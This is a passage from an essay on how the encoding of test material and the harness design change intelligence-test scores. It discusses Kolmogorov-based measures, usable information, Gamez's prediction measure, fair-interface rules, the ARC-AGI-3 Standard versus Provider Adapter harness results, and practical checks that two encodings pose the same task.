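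In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines without any such starting point. He proposed a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, with a move more likely when the current machine can imitate the next with a shorter program. The most natural machines would be those where the process spends the most time, which are the ones that others can imitate easily. But Leike and Hutter report that the process has no stable long-run distribution.

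Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, some standard machine with a short program. Leike and Hutter point out that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Their rigged machines are also fairly close to ordinary ones by this measure. One of them keeps AIXI to a fixed pattern of behavior as long as the pattern's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. It needs only 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The number of extra bits an ordinary machine needs to run the rigged machine's programs depends on how complicated the pattern is, and is small for a simple pattern such as "do nothing".

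Hibbard gives up on neutrality and recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and observations and actions that are numbers. He reasons that people describe the physical world largely in numbers, and that a learner has more ways to notice that two situations are similar when they are described numerically. This is sensible for quantities such as temperature, but it would be misleading for the puzzle grids of ARC. If black is 0, blue is 1 and red is 2, red is closer to blue than to black, but the colors have no such order in the puzzles. An advantage of the proposal is that everyone can see and debate the tester's choice.

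A tester can also use fewer environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives a general form of the formula that leaves open both the set of environments and the measure of complexity, as long as the weights have a finite sum. With a finite set of games and a computable measure of complexity, a tester could calculate the score. The weights would then be determined by the set of games and the language the designer writes them in.

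If no mistake is permanent and a learner like AIXI looks far enough ahead, it eventually behaves as well as possible whatever weights it started with. However, this guarantee covers only the long run, and a benchmark with 200 moves measures behavior before then.

The C-test uses a different safeguard. Hernández-Orallo gave each letter series one explanation much simpler than any other, which Legg and Hutter note makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, the lengths that two machines assign to the same explanation differ by at most some constant *c* bits. If the best explanation on one machine is more than 2*c* bits shorter than its nearest rival, it is therefore the best on both. This rule can help designers avoid puzzles with more than one defensible answer, but it doesn't address how a puzzle's presentation affects the score.

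### Information that a test taker can use

None of the theory so far accounts for the effort of working something out. Legg and Hutter leave it out deliberately, since they see no reason to call a machine less intelligent because it needs more computing power, but it is a serious omission when choosing an encoding.

Claude Shannon's older theory of information has the same gap. It measures, in bits, how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Reversibly re-encoding a puzzle does not change this quantity. A puzzle contains the same Shannon information about its solution whether it appears as integers, as integers read column by column, or as a picture with every cell visible.

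In the extreme case, a tester could encrypt every puzzle file with one fixed 128-bit key. Each puzzle then corresponds to exactly one scrambled file, so the Shannon information stays the same. Kolmogorov complexity barely changes, because a program that generates the scrambled file only has to add the key and a short encryption routine to the program that generates the puzzle.

A test taker with unlimited time could try every key and keep the one that turns the files into sensible grids. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Any real test taker without the key will score no better than chance. That score would not measure how well it solves grid puzzles, yet both theories treat the two files as practically equivalent. Reading a grid by rows instead of columns is a much milder change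 of encoding, and even that was enough to make GPT-4 fail on upright bars.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, repair the definition by asking what a limited observer can get out of the data. They first fix a family V of predictors, which contains the methods available to that observer. The *usable information* that an input X gives about an answer Y is

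```
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)
```

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty that remains when the best predictor in V predicts Y without X as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains with X as input. Each is the average of −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigns to the correct answer.

Suppose the question is whether the bar in a grid is upright, and half of the bars are. Without seeing the grid, the best prediction is 50%, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If some predictor in V can predict the answer perfectly from the integer file, the usable information is one bit. If no predictor in V can do better than chance on the encrypted file, the usable information is zero. If the best predictor in V for a third encoding is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, the usable information is about 0.28 bits. The Shannon information is one bit in all three cases, as long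 as each encoding is reversible.

This definition matches what testers see, because decrypting a file or redrawing a grid can increase usable information. In Shannon's theory, no processing of the data can add information. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's.

The drawback is that the amount of information now depends on the test taker. The best encoding for one family of predictors may be poor for another, so under this theory no encoding is neutral. To apply the theory, a tester also has to specify V, and nobody has a list of the methods available to a large language model. Choosing the encoding with the most usable information would not work either, because that encoding would state the answer and so fail Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's test of a fair interface.

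In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi and colleagues argue that two claims of standard theory mislead for observers with limited computing power: that a deterministic transformation cannot create information, and that the order of the data makes no difference. Their measure, *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure that such an observer can learn from data. It leaves out whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short seed into a long stream of apparent noise. This stream has very low Kolmogorov complexity because the seed and the generator make a short program that produces it, but an observer who cannot find the seed cannot use that program.

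Finzi and colleagues give practical ways to estimate epiplexity, and they found that the estimates differ between data sources and track how well models later perform. Usable information offers less to someone who does not know what to put in V. But they designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and most tests use models that are already trained. An encoding that a model could learn a lot from is not necessarily the one that a trained model reads best.

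### Gamez's measure of prediction

Another way to avoid choosing an encoding is to let the test taker's own senses supply it. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez (2021) imagines a person, a dog and a small robot in the same room. The person sees colours and recognises a map on the wall, the dog senses in detail where the smells are, and the robot receives only distances from its ultrasonic sensors. It would be unfair to ask the dog to predict colours or the person to predict smells, so Gamez has each of them predict its own future internal states, meaning what its sensors and memory will contain.

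He also objects to rewards. If a strong and a weak test taker form the same good plan for moving a heavy rock, only the strong one collects the reward, although they are equally intelligent. His formula for a single environment uses accuracy of prediction instead:

```
PI = (K / L) × Σ (1 − H)
```

H is the *Hellinger distance* between the predicted probabilities and the actual ones, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. The sum covers every internal state, every time for which there is a prediction, and every state of the environment that the test taker can distinguish. K is the length of the predictions after compression and L is their length before. The factor K/L keeps a test taker from getting much credit for predicting something monotonous. When Gamez adds up several environments, a similar factor prevents two nearly identical ones from counting double.

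Unlike universal intelligence, this measure can be computed. Gamez tried it on a simulated maze explorer whose four sensors reported whether the current square and the squares ahead, to the left and to the right were empty, a wall or a reward. *P* (Gamez, 2025) presents a later version, which he tested on a maze and on time-series data. It accounts for the complexity of both the predictions and the perceived environment, and he hopes it will place people, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, on which twice the score means twice the intelligence.

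The measure removes one kind of unfairness, because no test taker loses marks for lacking a sense. However, the perceived environment is the environment as the test taker encodes it, and that encoding affects the score. For example, a distance sensor that reports a number from 0 to 255 counts as one internal state in the 2021 formula if the robot's software stores the reading as one number, and as eight if it stores the eight binary digits separately. For a robot that predicts perfectly, every term in the sum is 1, so storing the digits separately makes the sum eight times as large, although the robot has the same information. The factor K/L may or may not cancel this increase, depending on how the experimenter writes the predictions to a file before compressing them. The score could therefore be wrong by a factor of eight, which is a large error on a ratio scale.

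Gamez's measure also depends on the choice of compression program, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of reference machine. He uses compression because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, and different compressors find different patterns. A compressor designed for text may miss the regularities in a picture and so overstate the complexity of a visual environment.

Gamez acknowledges that a brain has no official list of internal states. An experimenter could measure single neurons, groups of neurons, electromagnetic waves or blood flow, and must then decide which of these are states and which are predictions. In a computer, the experimenter could use the program's variables, which seem the obvious choice, or the contents of the memory chips. Gamez also describes how a system could inflate its score by creating many counters that go up by one at every step and correctly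 predicting their values. He suggests giving less weight to states with little connection to the environment, and searching small systems for the level of description that produces the highest score. For large systems, he accepts that the experimenter will have to settle for a reasonable choice.

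## Deciding which encoding each test taker receives

If no encoding is neutral, a tester has to choose one and justify the choice. There are three sensible policies: give every test taker the same encoding, find the encoding in which each test taker scores best, or give each test taker the encoding it was built for.

Suppose a sighted person, a blind person who reads braille and a language model all take a reading test. A tester who insists on one encoding gives both people the printed page and the model a photograph of it. A tester who wants the best encoding for each lets all three try several formats and counts only the highest score each one gets. A tester who goes by what the model was built for and what the people have learned to use gives the sighted person print, the blind person braille and the model a text file.

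### The case for each policy

When everyone gets the same encoding, a difference between two scores can't come from a difference in what the test takers received. Supporters of this policy can also argue that coping with an awkward format is part of intelligence. People at a testing centre do not have the puzzles reformatted for them, and on this view a machine that needs reformatting lacks an ability it should have. But the same input can handicap test takers very unequally. For example, a blind person's score on a printed test is no evidence about their reading comprehension.

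Searching for the best encoding makes sense when the encoding is not part of the ability being tested. People who study animals do this routinely. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention that researchers often ask zoo and aquarium curators which kinds of interaction and reward suit a particular animal. The search is also needed before claiming that a test taker lacks an ability, because a test taker that scores low in one encoding might score higher in another. The drawbacks are that the search takes effort and requires a rule about which encodings are fair.

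Using the encoding a system was built for takes much less work, since its developer has already done a lot of the searching. The developer chose certain formats, trained the system on them and sells it for use with them, so a test in those formats should predict how well it works for customers. However, developers want high scores, and this policy lets them influence the test conditions. It can also leave several encodings to choose from. GPT-4 was built for text, and Xu and colleagues gave it both rows of digits and lists of objects as text, but it did far better with the lists.

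The right policy depends on what the tester wants to claim. To rank systems under stated conditions, the tester can give them all the same encoding. To support a claim about what a system can or cannot do, the tester can search for the encoding that gives it the best score. To advise a buyer, the tester can use the encoding each system was built for. Many disputes about scores start when someone uses a score from one policy to support a claim that needs another.

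### Taking the highest score

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo turn the search for the best encoding into a formula. They assume that the tester has already settled on a channel, such as a screen or a loudspeaker, and varies only how to use it. A *configuration* combines the timing (exposure time and working time) with the resolution of the signal. The universal score of a test taker is then

```
U(π, M, Θ) = max       lim      Υ(π, M, θ, τ)
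             θ in Θ    τ → ∞
```

- π is the test taker.
- M is the class of tasks that defines the ability, such as all grid puzzles of a certain kind.
- θ is one configuration, and Θ is the set of configurations under consideration.
- τ is the time spent testing. Letting it grow without limit removes luck from the result.
- Υ is the score on any ordinary test of M, such as a time-limited version of Legg and Hutter's measure.

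Suppose that with unlimited testing a model would solve 40% of a set of picture puzzles when each cell is 10 pixels wide, 70% at 28 pixels and 65% at 40 pixels. If Θ contains only these three sizes, U is 70%.

The tester combines the results on all the tasks before taking the maximum, so a single configuration has to serve for the whole class. Choosing the best configuration separately for each puzzle would usually give a higher score. Kunda and colleagues' pooled total for Raven's matrices is this second kind of score, while the result for their best single combination of scan and strategy is closer to what the formula defines.

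The formula allows cheating if Θ includes a configuration that displays the answer, because taking the maximum selects that configuration. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo rely on their rule for fair interfaces to prevent this, and mention that one could express the rule mathematically by requiring a one-to-one correspondence between versions. An encrypted puzzle file would meet that requirement. They add that the correspondence needs further limits because converting one version into another may take a lot of computation.

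### Searching for the configuration

Nobody can test every configuration for an unlimited time, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo sketch an adaptive test that approximates the formula:

1. Start with an empty history.
2. Use the history to choose a task, a configuration and an amount of testing time.
3. Give the test taker that task in that configuration for that long, and record the result.
4. Add the task, the configuration, the time and the result to the history.
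5. Go back to step 2.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. After a poor result, the tester can try an easier task or change the configuration. After a good one, it makes sense to keep the configuration and move to a harder or more informative task. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend starting with configurations that take little time, because the tester can try many resolutions before moving to slower ones. Their earlier anytime test worked similarly, starting with very fast interaction and slowing down if the test taker did badly.

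If a tester shows a small puzzle for one second and gets a wrong answer, the puzzle may have been too hard or the exposure too short. If the tester then shows an easier puzzle for ten seconds and gets a right answer, either explanation could still be correct. The tester learns more by changing one thing at a time, for example by showing an equally hard puzzle for ten seconds. If the test taker solves it, the tester can keep the ten seconds and make the puzzles harder until the test taker fails again, then try larger cells.

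The procedure also assumes that the tester knows what the test taker wants and can therefore motivate it with rewards. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo discuss harder cases in which the tester does not know the rewards or the channel. In the hardest, the tester hasn't found the test taker yet, as in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Testing a language model is much easier, because the tester knows the channel and can usually state the goal in a sentence.

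### What a search can get wrong

The five steps contain no stopping rule because an untried configuration might always give a higher score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore expect the result to underestimate the ability. They call intelligence at most *semi-computable* in this setting, meaning that a tester can keep finding higher scores but can never confirm that one is the highest possible. The man whom doctors misdiagnosed for 20 years was underestimated in this way until someone tried cards arranged vertically.

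A practical remedy is to limit the search. If Θ consists of three image sizes and two text formats, the tester can try all five and report the best score, with the list attached. The result then applies to a known set of encodings, and others can add to the set. With a limited number of puzzles, though, the reported score tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy scores.

A test taker can also learn during a long search. Someone who has solved puzzles in nine formats may do best in the tenth only because of the practice. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that such a test mixes the ability a test taker had at the start with its potential to acquire more. They note that if the test taker is software, resetting it before each round can remove the problem.

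Testers usually reset a language model by opening a new conversation, which works as long as the developer does not keep the puzzles and train on them. But resetting is only safe when the test does not measure learning. If a test taker has to learn a game's rules while playing, wiping its memory between moves removes part of the ability the tester wants to measure. A dispute about one of the best-known AI benchmarks came to be mainly about how much memory a harness should preserve.

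### People with pictures, a program with strings

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) fitted the interface to each test taker by judgement, without a search. They used Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's prototype test to give the same exercises to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation, and adjusts the entries as it receives rewards.

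In each exercise, the player moves among three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil also move, each repeating the same pattern of actions. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, but the player has to find out which character is which. A player who moves at random averages zero. Each person took one of 20 tests, which had seven exercises and 350 moves apiece, and the program took all 20.

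The program received a description of what was in each cell, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later printed as a raw string of characters. People saw coloured squares, with neutral symbols for Good and Evil. For example, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues avoided marking Evil with a skull and crossbones because people would have known to stay away from it. They also wanted people to read the rewards easily, so they showed a positive reward as an upward arrow in a green circle. Both decisions follow the rule about not adding or hiding information.

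The average reward was 0.237 for people and 0.259 for Q-learning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and suspected that the test was not general enough to show the difference between people and the program. The conditions also favoured the program in some ways. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and used the best one. People got a single interface that nobody had tuned, and the researchers could not reset the people between exercises.

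The choice of encoding could hardly have affected the program's score. Q-learning looks up situations in a table, and any labels work equally well if each situation always has its own. Given pictures instead of strings, it would have filled in the same table and scored the same. People depend much more on the graphics, so if a tester had given everyone strings, the program would probably have won clearly, even though its own performance would not have changed.

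### ARC-AGI-3 and its original rule

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the ARC tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It uses small games instead of the still puzzles of earlier ARC tests. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and must discover the controls, rules and goal without instructions. The player has at most five action keys, an undo button and the option of selecting a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes give no advantage.

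The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

```
(actions in the human baseline / actions the player took)²
```

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, credit for beating the baseline is capped, and the final score is the average over all games. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that a model completed 40% of the games.

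People play the games on a screen, with cells shown as coloured squares, while models receive each board as a text grid. The benchmark has therefore always used different encodings for people and models, although ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the goal as replicating "the exact same testing procedure for all test-takers". The argument has been about which encoding the models should receive.

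The official leaderboard was originally going to use no harness. Some software still had to send the boards to the model, so this meant using the same minimal harness for every model, with the same short prompt and no tools. Whatever a model wrote in its reply carried over to the next turn. The foundation argued that a future general intelligence will not need special help with each new task, and that testing a model with a specially designed harness partly measures the intelligence of the harness's designers.

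The foundation had evidence for this. Researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The foundation took the large gain as a sign that reading the boards was not what held models back, and the lack of gain on the other game as a sign that such harnesses do not generalise. At launch, the best official score was 0.50%.

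### OpenAI's objection

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the 55 *semi-private* games, the hidden set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. OpenAI thought this was suspiciously low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so it looked at how the harness handled the model's earlier work. It published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

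The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and the brief notes beside them, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 boards fit within that limit, even at one character per cell.

OpenAI wrote its own harness that kept the private reasoning. When the history grew too long, the harness used *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

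This supports testing a system as its developer built it. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way. OpenAI's settings also avoid the foundation's main objection to harnesses, because saving a model's reasoning and summarising a long history add no knowledge of any particular game and work equally well for other long tasks.

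Still, a developer chose the settings and reported the gain for its own model, using the public games. The foundation had ruled out official scores on those games because anyone can study them. The public and hidden games also differ in difficulty. The foundation described the public ones as easier in its April paper, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. The 38.3% can fairly be compared with the 13.3%, but not with scores on the hidden games.

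### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model with both kinds of memory in September 2026. Its *Standard* harness keeps the notes that a model chooses to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, which for OpenAI means keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, where the effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

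| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

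The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

The bottom row suggests that saved reasoning was not the only cause. If "none" means that the model did no hidden reasoning, the Provider Adapter had no reasoning to save, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the long history is the most likely explanation. Oddly, the model did worse at "low" than at "none" with the Standard harness. Perhaps it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that harness keeps, when hidden reasoning was off. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

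The figure most people quoted, 99.9%, is the highest of twelve scores, so it is a small example of Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's maximum. Those twelve runs cost about $359,000, and few testers could afford to search many more configurations for every model.

ARC Prize now reports both numbers, with labels, and treats neither as the correct one. It says the Standard harness measures how models compare under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. It still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface. Reporting both is better than the original rule because buyers and people who rank models each get the number they need, and the gap between the numbers is also informative.

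### Encoding and memory in the two harnesses

Going by the descriptions from OpenAI and ARC Prize, the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from memory, not from the encoding of the board:

| Part of the interface | People | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board (encoding) | Coloured squares | Text grid | Text grid |
| Actions (form of the answer) | Buttons and keys | Text | Text |
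| Earlier reasoning (memory) | Whatever they remember | Notes the model wrote down | Hidden reasoning as well |
| Long history (memory) | Whatever they remember | Oldest messages dropped | Older material condensed |

The 37-point gap is therefore evidence that the interface matters, not that models read text grids badly. A test with pictures of the boards would be a separate experiment.

The encoding and the harness affect each other. A bulky encoding fills the available space sooner, so a harness that drops old messages will drop them after fewer moves. A harness that keeps only notes also gives the model a reason to re-encode the game. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote very compact notes. One recorded the turn number and then "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", for the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. This resembles the lists of objects that GPT-4 received, but Astra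 wrote it without a separate program. With the Standard harness, the score partly measures how well a model can re-encode the game in this way.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built its own board parsers, search programs and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the people in its study had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The distinction is fair, but the Standard harness's written notes are also a kind of scratch pad. The Provider Adapter is more like human play in one respect, since people remember their plans between moves, but they don't have a software record of their reasoning.

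This complicates the comparison with people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This shows that the model, given text and good memory support, plays more efficiently than a typical person given colours and no notes. The result is impressive, but it compares players with different interfaces, and no harness ARC Prize has used so far would make the interfaces the same.

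### Comparing scores from different harnesses

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the model's 99.9% score. News reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so the mismatch made an eightfold improvement look nearly thirteenfold.

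Even the corrected comparison doesn't show how much better Astra is than Sol when both models have good memory support. Measuring that also requires Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used as that score because it comes from the public set.

Here the mismatch exaggerated a real improvement. It can also reverse a ranking, as later scores show. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, gives results with both harnesses for two newer models, and a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The adapter score for Fable in this table is the 97.72% from ARC Prize's *Results*, which presumably used that harness, since it is far above the model's Standard score:

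| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Argon by 31 points when both use the Standard harness, which is the same for every model. The two are nearly tied when both use the Provider Adapter, which each developer designs for its own model. Comparing Argon's adapter score of 97.5% with Fable's Standard score of 81.2% would make Argon look 16 points better. The choice of interface also changes which model ranks first, since Fable leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores, unlike the Standard scores, are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models.

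Readers can easily make this mistake with published tables. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either harness, but the *Results* table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Fable is surely the stronger model, but readers can't be certain how large the gap is until they know which harness produced Haiku's score.

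## Checking that two encodings pose the same task

A score may change with the encoding because the two versions are different problems. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule that a fair interface neither adds nor hides information guards against this. If only one version reveals part of the solution, the gap between the scores is weak evidence about the test taker.

The one-to-one mapping they suggest as a mathematical form of the rule is a useful minimum. For example, it rules out a picture so dark that blue and black look the same, because two different grids would then produce the same picture. But an encrypted file also meets it, and although they want to limit the computation involved, they do not say what the limit should be. Even reasonable encodings that match one to one can differ in how much work they leave to the test taker and in what the test taker needs to know beforehand.

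### The work left to do

Herbert Simon distinguished two kinds of equivalence in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if each can be constructed from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, reaching the same conclusions from either one takes about the same amount of computation.

His example is a rectangle ABCD that is twice as wide as it is high. A line EF joins the midpoints of the two long sides, and another line joins the corners A and C. Do the two lines cross inside the rectangle? Someone who has only this description and the axioms of geometry has to prove a theorem. Someone with coordinates, say A = (0, 1), C = (2, 0), E = (1, 1) and F = (1, 0), can solve two equations:

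```
line EF:   x = 1
line AC:   y = 1 − x/2
crossing:  (1, 0.5)
```

Someone given a drawing only has to look at it. All three versions contain the same information, but most people find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest.

The amount of work an encoding leaves also depends on the solver. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, give the example of a set of points presented as a table of coordinates or as a graph. People easily see a smooth curve or a peak in the graph but not in the table. A program that finds the largest number in a column would find the table easier to use. Larkin and Simon add that a diagram is useful only to someone who has learned to draw conclusions from it, which may be why physics students often refuse to draw one.

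A tester can't require computational equivalence, since the usual reason for trying a second encoding is to find out whether it makes the task easier or harder. A more practical requirement is that the conversion should not do any of the work the test is meant to measure, or add work it isn't meant to measure. The tester therefore has to decide what the test measures before judging whether two versions are equivalent. Drawing the rectangle is fine in a test of whether people can use diagrams, but it ruins a test of whether they can prove theorems.

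### What the test taker already knows

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they see a new game. They built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, and takes a key to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its underlying structure, reward or shortest route.

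They recruited 120 people for each version, and nobody could play more than one. Players knew that they should use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but received no explanation of the goal. These are the averages:

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
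| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All object cues hidden at once | about 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of the 120 players did with plain blocks, presumably because nothing on the screen suggested that one block would open another. The 20-minute average is probably too low, because many people gave up on the plain-block version before finishing. Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to discourage quitting.

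Redrawing a game may also make it more cluttered, which could slow down any player. To test this, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program that started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds did not significantly affect its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's neural network, which is designed to treat similar patterns as having similar meanings. The control is imperfect because the program played a smaller game than the people did, and the averages cover only five successful runs per version. Even so, clutter is unlikely to explain most of the slowdown in people.

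Each state of a redrawn game corresponds to exactly one state of the original. But a person can infer something about the goal from a picture of a key, and the learning program cannot. Whether an interface adds information therefore depends partly on who is using it. *ARC-AGI-3* excludes numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go" to try to avoid this problem.

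Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* similarly reports that the two language models kept interpreting unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other games they knew.

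### Familiarity with a format

Besides knowing facts about the world, such as that keys open doors, a test taker can be familiar with the test's format. This familiarity can distort a comparison even if the pictures and symbols mean nothing outside the test.

ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, giving it the grids as integers. The prompt did not mention ARC or say which colour each integer stood for, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's viewer uses those colours for 3 and 6. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen enough ARC data in training to recognise the puzzles from the layout of the integers alone.

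The official scores come from private puzzles, so this does not mean that the model had memorised the answers. ARC Prize believed that familiarity with the format was helping models, but was not sure how much it helped or whether developers had trained on the format deliberately. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* later reported a verified score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for an upgraded version, which may also have had a great deal of practice with the format.

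People have the same difficulty with unfamiliar formats. Larkin and Simon point out that someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing both the language and the alphabet. They think training could fix this, but the reader would have to learn new habits.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of puzzles when they are written as integers and 50% when they are shown as pictures. The pictures may be harder to read, or the model may have had much more practice with the integers. If it solves only 60% when the integers are reassigned to different colours, about 20 of the 30 points probably come from its familiarity with the usual codes. The other ten could reflect practice with grids of integers in general, so they may not be due only to the pictures being harder to read.

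### Five checks

A tester can run the following checks on any pair of encodings. Where possible, the examples use the five-by-five puzzle with the falling red bar.

1. Decode the new version back to the original. A program can turn the list of objects into a grid and compare all 25 cells with the puzzle file. A list that gives only each object's colour, position, width and height passes on this puzzle, because both bars are rectangles. It fails as soon as three red cells form an L, since a full two-by-two square has the same width and height. Decoding finds lost information but not added information, so the tester should also check that a fixed program can produce the new version from the original without seeing the answer. Simon's example of the difference is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see in two ways. If a description labels one face as the front,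 anyone can recover the drawing from it, but the drawing does not settle which face is the front.

2. Permute the arbitrary symbols and test again. If 0 becomes 7, 1 becomes 9 and 2 becomes 4 throughout the puzzle, the row 0 2 0 0 0 becomes 7 4 7 7 7. The bar still falls, so a test taker that relies only on the pattern should do equally well. A drop suggests that it was using the familiar codes or, as some models have done, treating their numerical order as meaningful. It is worth running one version that keeps 0 for the background and one that doesn't, because a model may have learned to treat 0 as empty space.

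3. Run a trivial solver on each version. Suppose the question is how many objects the grid contains. A program that counts the lines beginning with a colour gets every answer right on the list, and the same program is useless on the grid of integers. So the list has made the question trivial. The solver should also include plain guessing, which scores about 25% if one version offers four possible answers and close to zero if the other asks the test taker to draw the grid. ARC Prize did something similar when it built ARC-AGI-3. Apart from the deliberately easy first levels, a random player was not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries. A random player ignores what is on the board, however, so comparing input encodings requires a solver that reads the input in some crude way.

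4. Look for groupings and labels that help with the answer. If a maze appears as coloured squares in one version and as a list with the entries "player", "wall" and "exit" in the other, the list has told the test taker where to go. Neutral names such as "object A" would solve this. File names and titles can cause the same problem. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 gave each game an informal name but published only a four-character code, so that the name would not hint at the goal or the rules. Groupings are harder to make neutral, because any list of objects has to divide up the grid somehow.

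5. Have people attempt both versions. Each person should see a given puzzle in only one version, as in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, because anyone who has solved it once already knows the rule. The tester can ask people to explain the rule as well as give the answer. If people who see colours say that the red bar falls to the floor, and people who see integers say that the 2s move down two rows, the example did not settle which rule was meant, and the puzzle needs another one.

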